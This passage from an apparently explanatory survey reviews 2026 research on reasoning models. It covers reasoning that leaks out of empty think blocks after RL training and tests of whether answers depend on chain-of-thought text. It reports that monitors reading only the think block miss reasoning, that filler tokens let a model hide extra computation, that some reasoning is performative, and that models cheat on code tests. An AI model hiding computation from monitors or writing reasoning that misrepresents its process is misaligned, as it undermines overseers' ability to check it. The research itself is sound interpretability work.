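Here π_0 is the original model, y_t is token t of the response, y_<t is everything before it, and p_T and p_N are the THINK and NO-THINK prompts. A higher score means the text looks more like the inside of a think block. The think win rate is the share of comparisons in which a response from the trained model scores higher than one of the original model's NO-THINK responses.

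The last measure looks inside the network. A model's activations are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Zhu and colleagues had the original model read the same text under both prompts and called the average difference in activations v. They then had the trained model read that text under the NO-THINK prompt and called its average difference from the original model δ. The shift towards THINK mode is

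α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

An α of 0 means no movement along the direction that separates the modes, and an α of 1 means movement by the full difference between them.

| Measure in NO-THINK mode, before → after training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
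| Think win rate | 50% → 84% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 94% |
| Activation shift α | 0 → 0.21 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.56 |

The trained models were still far from full THINK mode, in which the original models wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and 120 to 130 reflection words per response. The original 8B model's accuracy in that mode was 0.74.

These measures show that the models came to resemble their own THINK mode, but a model that learned a new way of solving problems might also write more and check its work more often. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened on the weights, the activations and the attention heads.

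### Scaling the weight update

Training changes the weights from W_0 to W_0 + ΔW. Zhu and colleagues multiplied this change by a factor c, without further training, to see where it was heading:

W = W_0 + c × ΔW

They ran the 8B model with these weights, again in NO-THINK mode. The table shows the results for the update after 67 training steps.

| Factor c | Accuracy | Average tokens | Responses with a closing think tag |
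|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 7,700 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 10,500 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 28,400 | 41% |

The most surprising result is that the scaled models wrote closing tags for think blocks they had never opened. The template had already closed the block, the reward didn't depend on the tag, and the original model never wrote one in 1,260 NO-THINK responses. Each affected response contained exactly one closing tag, typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in normal THINK mode. After the tag, the models often began a clean solution with the same words as in THINK mode. It is hard to see why a newly learned method of solving problems would include this habit.

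An update from early in training shows the same thing. After 15 steps, accuracy was only 0.19, barely above where it started. Multiplying that update by seven raised accuracy to 0.68.

No scaled model exceeded the original model's accuracy in THINK mode, which fits the idea that the update reactivates an existing ability. This ceiling is weaker evidence than the closing tags because many responses at large factors hit the token limit. Zhu and colleagues also tried the factors on the same 90 problems, so the peak scores are probably a little too high. The weights at c = 3 are far from any that training produced, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction of the update than about what the trained model was doing.

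### Exchanging part of the activations

To test the trained 8B model directly, Zhu and colleagues looked for the part of its activations that separates the two modes. They ran the original model on its own responses to 128 training questions under both prompts. At each layer, they took the average difference between the activations under the two prompts and the seven directions in which the remaining differences varied most. These eight directions span what they call the think subspace, a small part of the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space.

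They then ran the trained and original models on the same tokens. While the trained model wrote a response, they replaced its activations within the eight directions with the original model's and left the rest unchanged. Accuracy should fall if the gain depended on the activations in those directions. They also did the reverse, giving the original model the trained model's values. As a control, they exchanged activations within the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most, regardless of mode.

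| Model writing the response | Part replaced | Accuracy | Average tokens | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.189 | 2,700 | – |
| Trained | none | 0.411 | 7,000 | – |
| Trained | think subspace | 0.244 | 4,200 | 75% removed |
| Trained | control subspace | 0.361 | 6,200 | 22% removed |
| Original | think subspace | 0.300 | 4,500 | 50% transferred |
| Original | control subspace | 0.244 | 3,100 | 25% transferred |

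Swapping eight random directions had almost no effect on the trained model. The results for the think subspace are good evidence that the gain depends on activations linked to THINK mode, especially because Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of directions and the main comparison before seeing any AIME results.

The reverse experiment is less convincing. Each accuracy comes from 180 responses, so the difference between two conditions has a standard error of roughly 0.05 if the responses are independent. In the trained model, the think subspace lowered accuracy by 0.117 more than the control did, which is over twice the standard error. In the original model, it raised accuracy by only 0.056 more than the control did, which could be due to chance.

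The figures of 75% and 50% also don't divide the gain into parts, because a change can be necessary for most of a gain without being enough to produce it. For example, the trained model may have learned to use longer reasoning well, and lose that benefit when the exchange shortens its responses. In that case, the original model would not get the same benefit from the reverse exchange.

### Cutting attention to the empty block

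The two prompts differ only in the four tokens of the empty block. A model can use those tokens later only through attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this separately. Of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, about nine in ten place less than 1% of their attention on the block, and only seven place 10% or more on it.

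Zhu and colleagues zeroed the original model's attention to the four tokens of the empty think block while it read a fixed set of responses. Cutting off all heads from the block raised α to 1.11, so the model behaved internally as if it were in THINK mode, even though the prompt still contained the block. Cutting off only the 5% of heads that attended most to the block raised α to 0.78, while cutting off the same number of randomly chosen heads raised it to 0.03.

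They then tested whether training had changed the model through the same heads by replacing the output of one head at a time in the original model with that head's output in the trained model. One head in layer 18 produced 44% of the trained model's activation shift and was among the top 0.2% of heads by attention to the block. At all three model sizes, the three heads with the largest effects were in the top 5% by attention to the block. Training therefore seems to weaken the signal that keeps the model in NO-THINK mode. However, the effects of single heads can't be added up, and the models only read existing text in these tests, so the results help locate the source of the activation shift but not of the gain in accuracy.

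### Why GRPO would favor THINK-like responses

The reward does not depend on mode, so any push towards THINK mode must come from which responses are correct. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training questions from the original 8B model and divided them into groups of five, as in training. They compared each response's GRPO advantage with its think win rate, this time measured against all the sampled responses, so 50% is typical.

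| Correct responses in group | Advantage of a correct response | Its think win rate | Advantage of a wrong response | Its think win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | 57.8% | −0.45 | 51.9% |
| 2 | +1.10 | 54.3% | −0.73 | 52.2% |
| 3 | +0.73 | 46.8% | −1.10 | 45.2% |
| 4 | +0.45 | 40.5% | −1.79 | 38.0% |

Groups with one correct response usually come from hard questions, and responses to hard questions look more like THINK mode. GRPO gives the rare correct answers to these questions a large positive advantage and the wrong ones only a small penalty. On easy questions, where responses are more direct, it gives correct answers only a small advantage and the rare wrong ones a large penalty.

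This pattern alone wouldn't be enough, because the advantages within a group add up to zero, so each update contrasts right and wrong responses to the same question. But within groups, correct responses also had think win rates 1.6 to 5.9 points higher than incorrect ones. A little more exploration or checking seems to make a right answer slightly more likely, and training reinforces whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

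To test whether such small differences matter, Zhu and colleagues computed a single update from these responses, which raised α by 0.0075. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, α fell by 0.0022, so the increase depended on which responses were correct. At 0.0075 per update, the full shift of 0.56 would take about 75 updates, and the real run had 268. A weak preference could therefore be enough to produce the shift, although this test covers only the first update and later ones may have raised α less.

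### How far the conclusion holds

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a large part of the gain comes from reasoning the model could already do in THINK mode. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-8B, because they scaled the weights and exchanged the activations only in that model.

Much of what training changed lies outside the THINK direction. The shift along this direction was 0.56 of the difference between the modes, and the shift at right angles to it was 0.58. Replacing the activations along this direction alone removed only 22% of the gain, no more than the control did. The main result required seven more directions, and it is less clear what those represent.

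Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, address two of the other weaknesses, the single model family and the small number of samples. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model from another developer, sampling 16 responses to each of 120 contest problems. They also trained the models in three ways: with GRPO, by fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself.

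They used the average activations in each mode to find a direction between the modes, then reversed the trained models' movement along it. In nine versions that had improved and moved towards THINK mode, this removed 42% to 79% of the gain. In two versions that had moved the other way and become less accurate, the same reversal raised accuracy, which general damage to the model would not do.

Liu and Honavar's single direction removed far more of the gain than Zhu and colleagues' did, probably partly because Liu and Honavar built theirs from the different texts a model writes in each mode, while Zhu and colleagues held the text fixed. Liu and Honavar's direction therefore also reflects the style of the text. The exact share of a gain that comes from leakage depends on how researchers define the modes, but both studies find that the share is large in contest mathematics, the only subject either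 tests.

Training seems to do more than switch on habits the model already had, though the rest of its effect isn't necessarily new ability. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the original 8B model halfway towards THINK mode without training it, it wrote about as many reflection words as the trained model but reached an accuracy of only 0.29. Liu and Honavar also found that training produced fewer reflection words per point of accuracy gained. They suggest that GRPO may make existing reasoning more concise.

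For a hybrid model, THINK mode is the best starting prompt for comparison. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in that mode was 0.74 before training, and the trained model's is 0.31 lower. The original model used more than twice as many tokens as the trained one, so the fairest comparison would give both the same number.

### Finding reasoning in the answer

Qwen3-8B's think block contained no reasoning tokens before or after training, but its responses became 2.7 times as long. A developer who measures reasoning by counting tokens inside the tags would record zero throughout. A monitor that reads only the block would have nothing to check, and an app that hides the block would still show users all the reasoning in the response.

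The first step in detecting reasoning after an empty think block is to count all the tokens the model writes and compare the total with the original model's NO-THINK responses to the same questions. Another baseline is Gan and colleagues' limit, which is based on the solutions that follow a filled think block. Length alone can't distinguish reasoning from filler. A stray closing tag is a clear sign of reasoning, but it is rare, and Qwen3-8B wrote none until the researchers scaled its weights.

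Counting reflection words is quick, but the list of words has to fit the model. Liu and Honavar found that Qwen3 used the words on their Qwen list 19 times per 1,000 words in THINK mode, while MiniCPM used them 5 times. MiniCPM's reasoning relied more on words such as "since", "suppose" and "hence". Even a suitable list can mislead, as four possible responses to 17 × 24 show.

| Response after the empty block | Tokens in the block | Reflection words | Explicit inference |
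|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Let me think about this. The answer is 408. | 0 | 1 | No |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 17 × 20 is 340. Wait, I still need 17 × 4, which is 68. So 408. | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The last column uses the method of Lei and colleagues, in which another language model reads the text before the final answer without being told which model or setting produced it. This judge checks for a step such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option, and must quote the passage that supports its verdict. A restated question or a bare claim doesn't count. Five human annotators agreed with an average of 98.8% of the judge's verdicts.

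This test detects any written reasoning, including the ordinary worked solutions a model gave before training. To check whether training has moved the model towards its own THINK mode, a developer with the original weights can use Zhu and colleagues' scoring formula, which compares each response under the two prompts. Running both tests on the same questions before and after training shows whether the model has started to reason in its answers or has only changed how it reasons there.

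## Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning may not need that text to reach its answer. It can work out the answer internally and still write steps that lead up to it, either in the think block or after the block. To test whether the answer depends on the text, researchers change the text and check whether the answer changes, or they look inside the network for the answer before the text reaches a conclusion.

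### How useless text survives training

Information can get from the question to the answer through the written reasoning, or directly, because the model still attends to the question when it writes the answer. The accuracy reward is the same either way, and GRPO reinforces every token of a correct response equally, whether or not that token helped produce the answer.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question and gets four right, so right responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Three of the right responses and one of the wrong ones begin with "Let me restate the problem". The phrase has no effect on the answer, but the model tends to write it when it goes on to use a careful method. Responses with the phrase have an average advantage of +0.5, and those without it −0.5. If the model writes the phrase with probability q, the update changes its preference for the phrase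 in proportion to

q(1 − q) × (0.5 − (−0.5)) = q(1 − q)

The result is positive, so the phrase becomes more common. Once nearly all responses contain it, correct and incorrect alike, the reward does little to remove it.

A model can stop needing a written reasoning step as training continues. It may need to write out a multiplication early in training and later learn to do it in a single forward pass. Writing the multiplication then makes no difference to the reward, so the model may keep doing it. A penalty on length would discourage this, but could also favor compressed text that is harder to read.

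Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, showed that a reward readily reinforces whatever happens to accompany success. They trained a 7B vision-language model to rate image quality and added a neutral sentence to each prompt. For about 90% of the training images, the sentence appeared eight times if people had rated the image highly and once if they had not. When the test images followed the same pattern, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.891 with human ratings (1 means the same order). When the researchers reversed the pattern, the correlation fell to 0.594. For a control model, trained with the repetitions assigned at random, the correlation stayed between 0.822 and 0.825. This experiment concerns text in the prompt, but the reward also doesn't distinguish the causes of success from what merely accompanies it when the model writes the text itself.

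### Why hard problems should be different

A model's written reasoning can be irrelevant to its answer only if the model can reach that answer without writing. When a calculation has more dependent steps than the network has layers, the model has to write down intermediate results, as in the erasure experiments of He and colleagues. If a model reliably solves such problems, something it wrote must have carried those results.

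The argument is hard to apply to a real benchmark. Nobody knows how many steps of a given question a large model can fit into one forward pass, or whether it has memorized the answer from pretraining. Researchers therefore use the model's accuracy as a measure of difficulty, but a question can be hard without needing many steps, such as one that asks for an obscure date, which the model has to recall and can't deduce.

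### Cutting the reasoning short

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced early answering, in which the researcher cuts off the reasoning at some point and has the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same as after the full reasoning, the model did not need the rest to reach it.

Suppose the question is (17 × 24 − 58) ÷ 7, with the options 42, 50, 58 and 60. The model writes six steps and answers 50. We cut the text after each step, add a request for the final answer, and measure the probability the model assigns to 50. The probabilities in this example are invented.

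| Last step before the cut | Probability of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.30 |
| 17 × 4 = 68 | 0.35 |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 0.62 |
| 408 − 58 = 350 | 0.97 |
| 350 ÷ 7 = 50 | 0.99 |
| Check: 7 × 50 + 58 = 408 | 0.99 |

The first four steps raise the probability from about chance to 0.97, so this answer depends on them. The model can do the division in one pass without writing it out. The final check has no effect on this answer, but it could catch mistakes in other responses and so raise accuracy over many questions.

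With four options, some forced answers will match the final one by luck. Suppose that, before any reasoning, 70% of forced answers match. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, then

0.70 = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60

The estimate is therefore 60% rather than 70%.

The row for 350 illustrates another weakness of the test. The forced answer is 50, but the model may have done the division only when asked for an answer, not by the time it wrote 350. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes this problem on tasks with simple answers, where cutting the text just before the answer's probability jumps can leave enough for the model to work the answer out again. An unchanged answer shows that the model can reach it from the remaining text, but the model may not have reached it by that point in the original response.

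Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the answer's probability after each reasoning step in several families of reasoning models. They found that the models typically move from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step and well before the think block ends. The steps after this "commitment boundary" left the probability unchanged. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

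### Decoding the answer before the model writes it

A model's activations may encode its final answer before its text reveals it. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the activations partway through the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with two other methods on DeepSeek-R1 (the 671B version of May 2025) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. In the first, they cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer. In the second, a separate language model, called a monitor, read the same partial text and named the answer it indicated, or replied "N/A" if the text did not yet indicate one. They used four-option questions from two sets: MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

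On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing as if it were still undecided. They measured this as the difference between how fast accuracy rises over the text for the monitor and for each of the other methods. A difference near 0 means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as it becomes available inside the model.

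| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference nearly vanishes for R1 on the harder questions but falls by only about half for GPT-OSS, so GPT-OSS's reasoning on graduate-level science still seems partly performative.

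In 215 of 522 R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout the reasoning. One of these questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe favored the wrong version of the language until about the point where the model's text identified the difference between versions.

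Responses with constant high confidence contained less than half as many backtracks, sudden realizations and reconsiderations per step as the other responses (0.020 against 0.045), so such phrases are some evidence of real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent timing between individual phrases and shifts in the probe, so a developer can't use "wait" to locate a shift.

On MMLU, stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. So even on a benchmark where the text and the internal signal progress together on average, many responses continue long after the answer is available.

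The comparison probably makes the text look slower than it is, because a probe has to choose an option while the monitor can wait for clear evidence. A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues could decode image quality from the last token of the reasoning, more accurately after reinforcement learning than before. But when they shifted that token's activations along the direction that encoded quality, the correlation with human ratings changed by no more than 0.005. Early decoding therefore shows that the answer is available, but testing whether the model relies on it requires an intervention.

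### Corrupting a step

A researcher can also insert an error into the reasoning instead of removing text. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from the changed step. The error could be a wrong number or a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is right.

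The model can ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The next table gives each model's accuracy on the unmodified questions and the share of continuations that followed the error. The benchmarks are GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy, followed | MMLU: accuracy, followed | BBH: accuracy, followed |
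|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the error more often on benchmarks where they were less accurate. The kind of error could have caused this difference, because only the GSM8K questions had wrong numbers. Jia and Mu therefore put false statements into Gemma's GSM8K solutions, and Gemma followed 6.5% of them. When they put wrong numbers into multistep arithmetic problems from BBH, Gemma followed 64.5%.

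In the paper's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error accounts for 0.8%. That split seems to understate the effect of the kind of error, which mattered a lot in arithmetic, where Gemma followed only 18.6% of the false statements on the same problems. The clearest evidence that difficulty matters comes from within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error were the same throughout. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts".

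Questions about global facts don't need a long calculation, so the serial-computation argument gives no reason to expect their answers to depend on the written reasoning. A simpler explanation for the result is that a confident statement in the text can override the model's knowledge of a fact, especially when that knowledge is weak. Following an error is evidence of this override.

A model that doesn't follow the error may have read it closely and rejected it, or may have ignored it. Jia and Mu had a language model sort these cases, and the share it labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of the instructions. Human annotators agreed with one another in every case on whether the model had followed the error, but they found that the automatic labels overcounted cases where it had done so on BBH. In a random sample, the annotators' rate for BBH was 24%,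 compared with 44% from the automatic labels. Their BBH rate was still higher than their rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

The distilled R1 model followed few of the inserted errors on any benchmark, which Jia and Mu attribute to a habit of checking its work. However, they corrupted only the steps it wrote after its think block, when it had already reasoned at length and could still attend to that reasoning. The low rates therefore don't show whether the model needed the reasoning in the think block. Testing that requires putting the error inside the block.

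### Swapping the reasoning or replacing it with filler

In a study of image quality, Li and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. All the models reasoned in a think block before giving a score. The researchers kept the image the same but replaced the model's reasoning with its reasoning about another image, or with filler of the same length. They also swapped the base and trained versions' reasoning about the same image. Here are the correlations between the models' scores and human ratings on the test set of the dataset used for training.

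| Model | Own reasoning | Reasoning about another image | Filler | Reasoning from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.651 | 0.876 |
| Trained, 7B | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.893 | 0.879 |
| Base, 32B | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.593 | 0.792 |
| Trained, 32B | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.806 | 0.659 |

The base models lost almost all of their accuracy when given reasoning about the wrong image. But they did no worse when filler replaced the reasoning, because without a description they could judge the image directly. So a score can depend heavily on text that the model doesn't need. A test that removes information will miss this dependence, which shows up when false information is inserted, though that can't show whether the model needs the text.

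Reinforcement learning made the 7B model's score much less dependent on the text. It also improved the text, since the base model's correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.876 when it used the trained model's reasoning. A model's reasoning can therefore improve while its score comes to depend on that reasoning less. The 32B model still relied more on its text and lost accuracy when given the base model's. Training the 7B model with a different reward, for ranking pairs of images correctly, made it depend on the text even less, with a drop of only 0.011 after the swap. Most of the evidence in this task is in the image, so the results may not carry over to mathematics.

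Researchers can also use filler to test whether extra tokens alone help a model. In 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* found that they did, but only in models trained to use filler. Goyal and colleagues similarly found that special pause tokens did not help ordinary pretrained models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 recent models without such training. They had each model answer either directly or after a fixed sequence, such as counting numbers or animal names. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, solving five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code.

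Many models did better with filler, by up to 13 percentage points. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the answer. In another experiment, filler let Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task. A reader of the output would not have seen the extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that filler would help a model evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehavior.

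The gains varied widely. For Qwen3-235B, every kind of filler helped with counting variables, but none helped with nested arithmetic. On multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm without worked examples in the prompt helped the most with five or ten examples. Lists of words made another Qwen model stop using its answer format, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The 13-point gain is also the largest among many combinations of model, task and filler.

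Extra computation may not explain every gain from filler. In one experiment on multiplication, the benefit remained even when the filler could not attend to the question. The model therefore couldn't have been working on the question in those positions, and a change in how it distributes attention is a more likely explanation. Filler also performed worse than ordinary written reasoning. These results show that models can do useful work without readable text, but not that filler can replace the words in a normal response.

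### Deleting and isolating steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested individual sentences in 16 models. They asked each model to think step by step, split its response into sentences, and put all but one of them into a new prompt with the question. Necessity is the share of deletions that change the answer. To measure sufficiency, they gave the model one sentence at a time and counted how often it recovered the original answer. They combined the two as

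score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If two of six deletions change the answer and one sentence recovers it on its own, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28. The table covers film review sentiment and GSM8K mathematics.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity, sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1%, 98.2% | 8.8%, 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8%, 91.4% | 4.8%, 88.7% |
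| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5%, 79.5% | 1.4%, 90.9% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4%, 96.8% | 15.7%, 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 39.8%, 44.3% | 91.3%, 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3%, 1.6% | 87.5%, 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes answers depend on the written reasoning, but their experiment doesn't support conclusions this strong. For closed models such as o4-mini, the sentences came from the displayed response, not the hidden reasoning. o4-mini could also reason privately again before answering the new prompt. For the R1 models, they don't specify whether the sentences included the think block.

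The result for o4-mini on sentiment is also hard to believe. The prompt still contained the review, and only two answers were possible, so guessing would have matched the original answer about half the time. The 1.6% match rate suggests that the software often found no answer. Missing answers would lower sufficiency and raise necessity, the pattern that Basu and Chakraborty interpret as genuine reasoning. They had found a similar fault in another test, where correcting the answer extractor changed Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

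Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of training methods also has problems. They used Grok-4's behavior in the test to classify its reasoning mode as not trained by reinforcement learning, so it can't count as independent evidence. The two DeepSeek models were distilled from R1 rather than trained by reinforcement learning. They themselves cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

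Low necessity is also ambiguous because written solutions often repeat themselves. If two sentences each contain the conclusion, deleting either one leaves the other, so necessity can be zero even if the model relies on them. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if there are k separate routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require about 1,000 routes. But 1/k is only an upper limit, so 0.1% is also consistent with two routes, where the limit is 50%.

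Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% on mathematics with written steps and 2% without them, although deleting single steps almost never mattered. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding because the steps help as a group but no single one is essential. The idea is reasonable, but the numbers may again reflect a problem with extracting answers from the model's output. Kimi's accuracy without steps was 3% on sentiment, far below guessing, and was 0% when they tried three different answer formats.

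### Measuring and training the route through the text

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines three properties of the reasoning as a whole. Let P be the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer, and let H measure uncertainty and I measure shared information. The reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer (H(A | C) is low), complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once we know the reasoning (I(P; A | C) is close to zero), and necessary if changing it changes the answer.

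Sufficiency is desirable here, but in the single-sentence test a high value counts against the reasoning. The leaked answer key in the tutoring example shows that reasoning can be sufficient without being complete or necessary. The written multiplication is sufficient because anyone who reads it would expect 408. It is incomplete because the answer depends on a key the text doesn't mention, and unnecessary because the model would copy the key whatever it wrote.

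To measure completeness and necessity, the researchers blocked the answer's attention to the prompt or to the reasoning and recorded how much the answer's probabilities changed. They also calculated the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes at each token, and compared the prompt's share with the reasoning's.

They checked these metrics on two models, one of which acknowledged much more often when a hint had changed its answer. The gradient metrics ranked the two models as expected, but blocking attention to the reasoning ranked them in the wrong order on necessity. With only two models, an uninformative metric has an even chance of getting the order right, so failing this check is stronger evidence against a metric than passing is for it. Blocking attention to the prompt is also limited because the activations at the reasoning tokens have already absorbed information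 from the prompt, which the answer can still use even if the words don't express it.

Jia and colleagues then used the same idea in training. The model writes its responses as usual and gets the usual rewards, but the update favors the route through the text. They tried four methods:

- blocking the answer's attention to the prompt while computing the update;
- leaving that attention in place but stopping the update from strengthening it;
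- letting only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in weights;
- disturbing the prompt's activations so that the answer can't rely on them as easily.

Researchers trained Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on arithmetic with hints, on repairing code whose tests a model could pass by cheating, and on ordinary mathematics. They report that their training methods made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the text, and in some settings made models less likely to follow wrong hints. These behavioral results are more convincing than the improvements in the gradient metrics, because the training methods act on some of the same connections those metrics measure.

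Basu and Chakraborty propose a more direct reward, which a model earns when deleting one of its reasoning steps changes the answer. They tried it on a 1.5B model with 200 questions and did not measure afterwards whether the steps were necessary to the answer. Such a reward could also produce a brittle model, because a model that fails whenever any sentence is missing would score well.

Another approach compares a model's activations with what it writes. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the activations at each layer into the words those activations make the model more likely to write. Their method, VERITAS, starts with pairs of responses to the same question, one labelled "faithful" and the other "unfaithful", and finds the words that best separate them at each layer and stage of the reasoning. A simple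 classifier then uses these patterns to label new responses.

Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy of 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for a Llama 3.1 model, where 0.5 is chance. It was much weaker on difficult biology questions. Early answering, a truncation test, scored between 0.505 and 0.722 on the same datasets with Qwen3, so it is an unreliable detector of responses labeled unfaithful. VERITAS can flag responses for closer inspection, but it relies on patterns that correlate with the labels, so errors in the labels carry over to its results. It doesn't test what would happen to the answer if the written reasoning were different.

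### Is the reasoning mainly latent?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default study reasoning as a sequence of internal states that the written text only partly shows. Wang compares this account with two others, one in which reasoning happens mainly through the visible text and another in which performance improves mainly because the model does more computation in sequence, whatever form that takes.

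Wang argues that reasoning doesn't happen mainly in the visible text, because models often leave out what influenced them and probes can detect answers before they appear in the text. He also argues that extra computation isn't the main explanation, because it doesn't explain why changing particular internal features can improve reasoning without a written chain. He concedes that many of these experiments also changed the amount of computation, and that a probe alone doesn't show what a model uses. Reasoning can also happen mainly in the text when a task forces the model to work through explicit intermediate steps. Wang would give up his default view that reasoning happens mainly in internal states if experiments with equal computation repeatedly showed that changing the text has more effect than changing those states.

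Some results already point that way on hard tasks. Gemma followed 64.5% of wrong numbers in multistep arithmetic, so changing a single number in the text often changed the answer. Jia and Mu tried to change whether Gemma followed an error by pushing its activations along directions found with probes. Pushing along one direction had no effect, and the strongest version with eight directions changed 14 of the 57 cases in which Gemma had followed the error. This isn't the matched comparison that Wang asks for, and a different intervention on the activations might work better, as exchanging activations between THINK and NO-THINK modes did in Qwen3-8B.

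Part of the dispute is about words, since internal states produce every written token and no transformer reasons in text alone. Someone who wants to monitor a model needs to know whether an intermediate result has to appear in the text before the model can continue. Wang's default fits easy questions well, but on long calculations it can lead readers to miss a real dependence on the written text, because the internal states at a later step may require the number that the model wrote earlier.

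### Difficulty and the conclusions each test allows

Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that the answer depends more on the written reasoning when the question is harder for the model. On easy questions, the answer is often available before the reasoning and errors in the text rarely change it, whereas on questions near the limit of the model's ability, the answer tends to emerge along with the text and reflect errors in it. The same pattern appears with model size. On MMLU, probes could decode the full R1 model's final answer early in the reasoning, but for its 1.5B distilled version they started near chance and improved mainly in the second half.

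The evidence is weaker for the largest models. The corruption results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while the largest models have been studied with truncation and probing, which are weaker evidence of what a model actually uses. Difficulty can also make a model depend on the written reasoning for two different reasons. The model may need to write down results that don't fit into one pass, or it may have low confidence in its answer and follow whatever the text contains.

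| Test and result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation leaves the answer unchanged | The model can reach this answer without the remaining text | Whether it had already settled on the answer at the cut |
| Truncation changes the answer | The remaining text or its extra tokens contributed | Whether the words themselves mattered |
| The answer follows a corrupted step | The text can override what the model would otherwise answer | Whether the model needs the text |
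| The answer survives a corrupted step | That error did not control the answer | Whether the model ignored the step or corrected it |
| Deleting one sentence has no effect | The model doesn't need that sentence given the others | Whether it needs the text as a whole |
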